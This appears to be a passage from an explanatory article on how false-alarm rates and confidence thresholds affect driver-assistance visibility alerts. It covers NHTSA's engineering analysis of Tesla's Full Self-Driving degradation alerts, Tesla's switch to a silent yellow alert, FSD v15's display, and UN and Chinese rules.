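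Raising the threshold makes each alert more likely to be correct, but the monitor then misses 30 failures in a million minutes instead of five. Even with the better monitor, which has a tenth of the false alarms, about half the alerts are false. In thick fog, the original monitor's alerts are nearly always correct, provided that its error rates stay the same. A car could therefore lower the threshold when a weather report or the angle of the sun indicates that a failure is more likely.

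The last row shows that as sensing improves, real alerts become rarer but false alarms don't, so drivers have even less reason to believe an alert. A manufacturer that reduces failures also has to reduce false alarms to keep its alerts credible.

A two-level alert can also help here. Suppose the car shows a silent yellow icon at the original threshold and adds a red message and a chime at the higher one. In a million minutes, the chime sounds 170 times, and 70 of those alerts are real. Another 925 alerts stay yellow, and only 25 of those are real. The driver hears a chime about four times a year and has good reason to respond to it. But a distracted driver could easily miss the 25 failures that trigger only the yellow icon.

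Real monitors may have much higher false alarm rates than the one in this example. The monitors described earlier, which predict missed objects or driving errors, raised false alarms in anywhere from a few per cent of frames to most of them. Fog and glare should be easier to detect than a missed pedestrian, because they last longer and affect the whole image. But manufacturers don't usually publish the error rates of their alerts, so people outside the companies can't tell how much easier it is in practice.

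### The investigation of Tesla's degradation alerts

NHTSA has asked Tesla for error rates of this kind in an investigation of its "Full Self-Driving" software (FSD). The agency opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, in October 2024, after four reports of crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe*, this is the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall. The number of cars covered rose from about 2.4 million to 3.2 million.

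The alleged defect is that FSD doesn't detect when poor visibility has degraded its sensing or warn the driver appropriately. NHTSA defines poor visibility as glare, fog, airborne dust and anything else the car can't clear. It excludes ordinary rain and darkness because wipers and headlights can deal with them.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the preliminary evaluation, traces the alerts to mid-2021, when Tesla was switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone. Tesla developed a system to detect when the cameras were no longer working well. A fatal crash occurred on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported the crash on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. The timing suggests that the crash prompted the update, though NHTSA doesn't say so directly.

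The agency has counted nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Nine crashes are enough to raise the question of whether the alerts work, but they can't show how often the alerts fail, because the count leaves out every drive on which an alert came in time and the driver took over. The count may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling kept it from identifying crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting in some periods. NHTSA has since asked Tesla for the monthly distance driven in each mode, which would help to calculate a crash rate.

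Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. Even in those three, the update might not have prevented the crash, since an earlier alert only helps if the driver notices it and has time to act. By Tesla's estimate, most of the crashes would probably have happened anyway. In its summary of the same title (2026), which opened the engineering analysis, NHTSA raises concerns about the system both as first released and as later updated. When NHTSA wrote the summary, it didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency is also analysing six more recent incidents that may be related.

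### The threshold behind each alert

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla a letter with 24 numbered requests, several of which concern how confidence scores lead to alerts. The agency wants a list of every alert that drivers can get in poor visibility, with the conditions and confidence threshold that trigger each one. It also asks for each alert's text size, colour, screen position and duration, and the loudness and pitch of any sound. Tesla has to say whether drivers can swipe an alert away or turn it off, and which studies of human behaviour contributed to the design.

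NHTSA can learn little from a threshold alone. If the score isn't calibrated, a threshold of 0.7 could mean that the cameras are almost certainly impaired or that they are probably fine. A software update can also change what a score of 0.7 means, even if the threshold stays the same. To judge the alert, the agency needs to know how often it is right and how early it comes.

NHTSA asks Tesla to break the delay into parts. It asks for the time from when an obscuring condition first comes into view until the system recognises it, and from recognition until the system decides whether to stay engaged. It also asks for the time from first detection until the alert, and from the alert until the system disengages. Suppose the system recognises a fog bank three seconds after it comes into view, alerts the driver two seconds later and disengages one second after that. The driver gets one second's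 warning before the system disengages, although the fog has been visible for six seconds. If Tesla reported only the two seconds between recognition and alert, the delay would look much shorter than it was.

The same request covers conditions in which the system stays engaged and conditions that it can't recognise. NHTSA also wants the maximum distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. The agency could use those distances to work out whether a car has room to stop at a given speed. For example, if FSD could detect a stopped vehicle in fog only 80 metres ahead, the driver of a car travelling at 100 km/h would have to react within about a second to stop in time.

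For each crash, Tesla must report the number of degraded-visibility alerts during the drive and the time between the last one and the impact. NHTSA sorts these alerts into visual, visual with sound, and "non-driver facing". If the software recorded an alert but didn't show it to the driver, the system had detected the problem, and fixing it would require a different threshold or display. Better detection would be needed only if the software never recognised the condition.

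### Error counts for "Vision Failsafe"

NHTSA also asks about two pieces of software called "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". In its letter, the agency doesn't explain how they work, but it treats them as classifiers that decide when vision has become too poor. For each one, it asks for the threshold and the number of false positives, false negatives, true positives (poor visibility that the software flagged) and true negatives (clear scenes that it didn't flag).

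To see what NHTSA could learn from these counts, suppose the developers of the monitor in the earlier example tested it on 1,000 recordings with degraded visibility and 9,000 with clear visibility.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility degraded | 950 | 50 |
| Visibility clear | 9 | 8,991 |

The warning system catches 95% of the degraded cases and raises false alarms in 0.1% of the clear ones, as before. In this test, 950 of its 959 alerts (99%) are correct. On the road, where failures are much rarer, the same rates would make only 9% of alerts correct. A manufacturer could truthfully report the 99% figure even if drivers had learned to ignore the alerts because most were false.

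NHTSA therefore needs to know the mix of recordings as well as the counts. It asks for the sizes of the training, validation and test sets, the number of examples of fog, glare and airborne dust in each, and ten randomly chosen examples of every condition that triggers the failsafe. The number of examples also affects how precisely the catch rate can be estimated. If a test set contains only 20 recordings of dust and the software catches 19, the true catch rate could still be below 80%.

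Tesla also has to say whether it changed the thresholds because of "direct photon counting", a method of processing camera data that it has presented as a solution to glare. If the method makes the cameras work better in glare, a higher alert threshold might be justified, but if it helps less than Tesla expects, the new threshold would suppress alerts that drivers still need.

### Fewer false slowdowns, more missed hazards

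NHTSA also asks about FSD updates since April 2023 that reduced false detections, and the needless braking they cause, in poor visibility. It asks how Tesla made each change, giving threshold tuning, more training data and better labels as examples, and how the change affected missed detections. Tesla had a strong reason to reduce needless braking, because NHTSA had received 758 reports of it by May 2022 in a separate inquiry into unexpected braking (NHTSA, 2022).

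Better labels can reduce both false detections and misses, whereas a higher threshold reduces false detections but can add misses. Those extra misses could be serious in fog, where even a real vehicle may get a low score. Suppose a stopped lorry scores 0.9 in clear air and 0.4 in fog, while patches of glare score up to 0.45. A threshold of 0.5 keeps the car from braking for glare, but also makes it miss the lorry in fog. If Tesla measured the result mostly on clear days, the higher threshold would appear to have no drawback.

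NHTSA has published nothing that shows Tesla made this mistake. The agency is asking for the counts before and after each change to find out whether Tesla did.

### From a red alert with a chime to a silent yellow one

In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asks what led to the decision, and whether Tesla studied the change's effect on safety and on drivers' ability to recognise that they need to intervene. Electrek describes the change as softening the alert that warns drivers the system can't see.

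There could be a good reason for it. If most of the alerts were false or needed no immediate action, a red message with a chime would have led drivers to ignore red messages and chimes, including more urgent ones. A yellow icon would then be more accurate. Tesla doesn't appear to have publicly given this or any other explanation.

Removing the sound is harder to defend than changing the colour, because drivers who aren't looking need the alert most. An attentive driver can already see the fog or glare. The change would be easier to defend if a louder alert still followed when visibility got worse, but neither the letter nor Electrek's report says whether one does.

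### Tesla's answers so far

Tesla tells drivers they have to supervise FSD. A footnote on its website, which NHTSA quotes in the letter, says the software doesn't make the car autonomous. On that view, a driver who is watching the road shouldn't need an alert to notice fog. But NHTSA also lists 15 public statements from Tesla's publicity and asks the company whether each one implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes those posts has little reason to take over when fog appears.

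Tesla has also argued that its cameras are getting better, saying in an April 2025 earnings call that direct photon counting eliminates the degradation that glare causes. NHTSA has asked for the test results and a list of the cars with the feature. Even if the feature works as described, it would probably help less in fog and dust, which scatter or block the light before it reaches the camera.

Musk defends using cameras alone by arguing that radar can make the combined system worse. In messages to Electrek's editor, he wrote that vision had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio. He accepted that high-resolution radar with vision would be better than vision alone, but said that no such radar existed when Tesla made its choice. In theory, adding a poor sensor can't lead to worse decisions if the software has accurate error rates for that sensor, because it can then give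 the sensor very little weight. But those rates can easily be wrong, and a radar that reports bridges as obstacles may then cause needless braking. Still, low sun doesn't blind radar, so radar could be most valuable in the conditions under investigation.

During the preliminary evaluation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system and has asked for all related messages and tests. The document's contents aren't public. Electrek concludes that it almost certainly shows radar detecting what cameras miss, which is a plausible guess from the title.

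Tesla's answers were originally due on 12 August 2026. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), the agency gave Tesla until 23 September for eight of the requests, including those about alert thresholds, the individual crashes and false braking. The answers about the yellow alert and Vision Failsafe were still due in August. An overview by Digital Trends (2026), written after a crash in mid-October, reports no outcome. NHTSA hasn't established that the alerts are defective, and an engineering analysis can end without a recall.

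### What drivers can see on the screen

Tesla's screen has long shown a drawing of the car's surroundings, with nearby vehicles and people as simple models. In November 2026, Tesla began releasing FSD version 15 to a group of early users, with a wider release planned for December. The new version replaces the drawing with "Tesla Reality View". According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), a network generates a continuous view of the road as if from a camera above the car. Tesla says drivers can use it to see and control what FSD plans to do.

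This could help a supervising driver in one respect. If the display shows that the car plans to go straight on and the driver can see a closed lane ahead, they can intervene before the car gets there.

A realistic picture could make the network's uncertainty harder to see. A generative network can draw a sharp, solid road even when fog has left it with little information, because it has learned what roads usually look like. With the older drawing, a driver could notice that a vehicle was missing or kept changing shape. It isn't yet known whether Reality View hides such signs. Tesla could blur the parts of the picture where the network's confidence is low, but the release notes don't mention this or any other display of confidence.

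According to the notes, the new software's "critical intervention rate" is also 25 times better. This is Tesla's own figure, and fewer interventions doesn't necessarily mean fewer sensing failures. But if sensing failures did become 25 times rarer while false alarms stayed as common, a much smaller share of alerts would be real, as in the last row of the earlier table.

Version 15 also changes how closely the car monitors its driver. Digital Trends reports that, according to Tesla's manual, the cabin camera's monitoring doesn't activate when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes, or when the lighting is poor. Version 15 makes monitoring available more often with hats and sunglasses, but less strict in the faster driving profiles. A silent visibility alert relies heavily on this monitoring, since only a driver already looking up will see it.

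General Motors and Ford sell hands-free Level 2 systems whose warnings also mainly concern the system's status and the driver's attention. GM's Super Cruise has a light bar on the steering wheel that is green while the system is steering, flashes green when the driver has looked away for too long, and flashes red, with a beep or a vibrating seat, when the driver has to take over at once. Ford's BlueCruise shows messages and blue graphics in the instrument panel when hands-free driving is available or active, and adds sounds if the driver doesn't look back at the road. Both companies warn in their manuals that bad weather, strong light or dirt can impair the sensors.

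Drivers can see the light bar without looking down at a screen. Like the likelihood alarms described earlier, it has several levels, but they show how urgently the driver has to respond, not the system's confidence. A driver whose light is green can't tell whether the system is detecting everything easily or is close to handing back control. No car on sale appears to show its driver a confidence level, as a number or a gradual scale.

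### What the rules require

UN Regulation 157 sets requirements for approving Level 3 lane-keeping systems for motorways in the countries that apply it. The car has to detect conditions that shorten the range of its sensors and compensate for them, for instance by slowing down, handing control back or not switching on. It has to escalate a takeover request within four seconds of issuing it. It must also wait at least ten seconds after the request before it starts to bring itself to a stop, unless there is a severe failure. People in Lu's experiment needed seven to 12 seconds, so ten may be just enough for a driver who has been watching a film.

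The regulation also requires the car to record certain events, such as activation, takeover requests and emergency manoeuvres, but not confidence scores. After a crash, an investigator could find out when the car issued a takeover request, but not whether a score had stayed just below the threshold for a request during the previous 20 seconds.

UN Regulation 171, which covers Level 2 systems, requires the car to check that the driver is paying attention and to escalate its warnings if not. The car must also tell the driver when it detects that it has reached its limits. This offers little protection against the failure NHTSA alleges, because there the system doesn't detect that its cameras are impaired. The regulation also bars manufacturers from describing a system in a way that misleads customers about its abilities, which is close to what NHTSA is asking about Tesla's 15 statements.

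Neither UN regulation requires a manufacturer to measure a network's confidence, log it or show it to the driver. A manufacturer may use confidence scores to detect that the car has reached its limits, but it could also use a visibility sensor or a map.

China has made its rules for Level 2 systems mandatory. The new standard, GB 47955—2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets separate requirements for single-lane systems, multi-lane systems and systems that follow a navigation route. About 70% of new passenger cars in China have had a combined driver-assistance system since the start of 2026, and more than 30% have had one that follows a route, according to Global Times' *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026).

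The industry ministry's statement, published in 新京报's *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), describes a mandatory national standard with requirements for data recording, warnings and controls, written instructions and training for users. Inspectors will test cars on a track and on public roads and check the manufacturer's documents. The ministry says the standard is more detailed than Regulation 171 on the conditions a system is designed for, driver monitoring and what users must be told. It also adds track tests with set conditions for passing.

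Training could warn drivers about a problem before the system detects it, which alerts can't do. For example, drivers could learn before their first trip that low sun can blind the cameras. But people forget instructions, and a driver whose car has coped with low sun fifty times may stop believing them. The ministry's statement doesn't mention confidence scores, but it is a short summary and could leave out technical clauses on what cars must record, so we can't tell from it whether the standard requires cars to log the scores.

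A separate Chinese standard for Levels 3 and 4 takes effect on 1 July 2027. It requires cars to drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive person and specifies when they must start a minimum-risk manoeuvre, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*.

In the United States, manufacturers don't need government approval before they sell a driver-assistance system. NHTSA monitors cars already on the road, investigates crashes and can require a recall if it finds a defect. It therefore learns an alert's threshold or false alarm rate mainly by asking the manufacturer after something has gone wrong. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA warns that failing to answer fully and on time could cost the company up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million.
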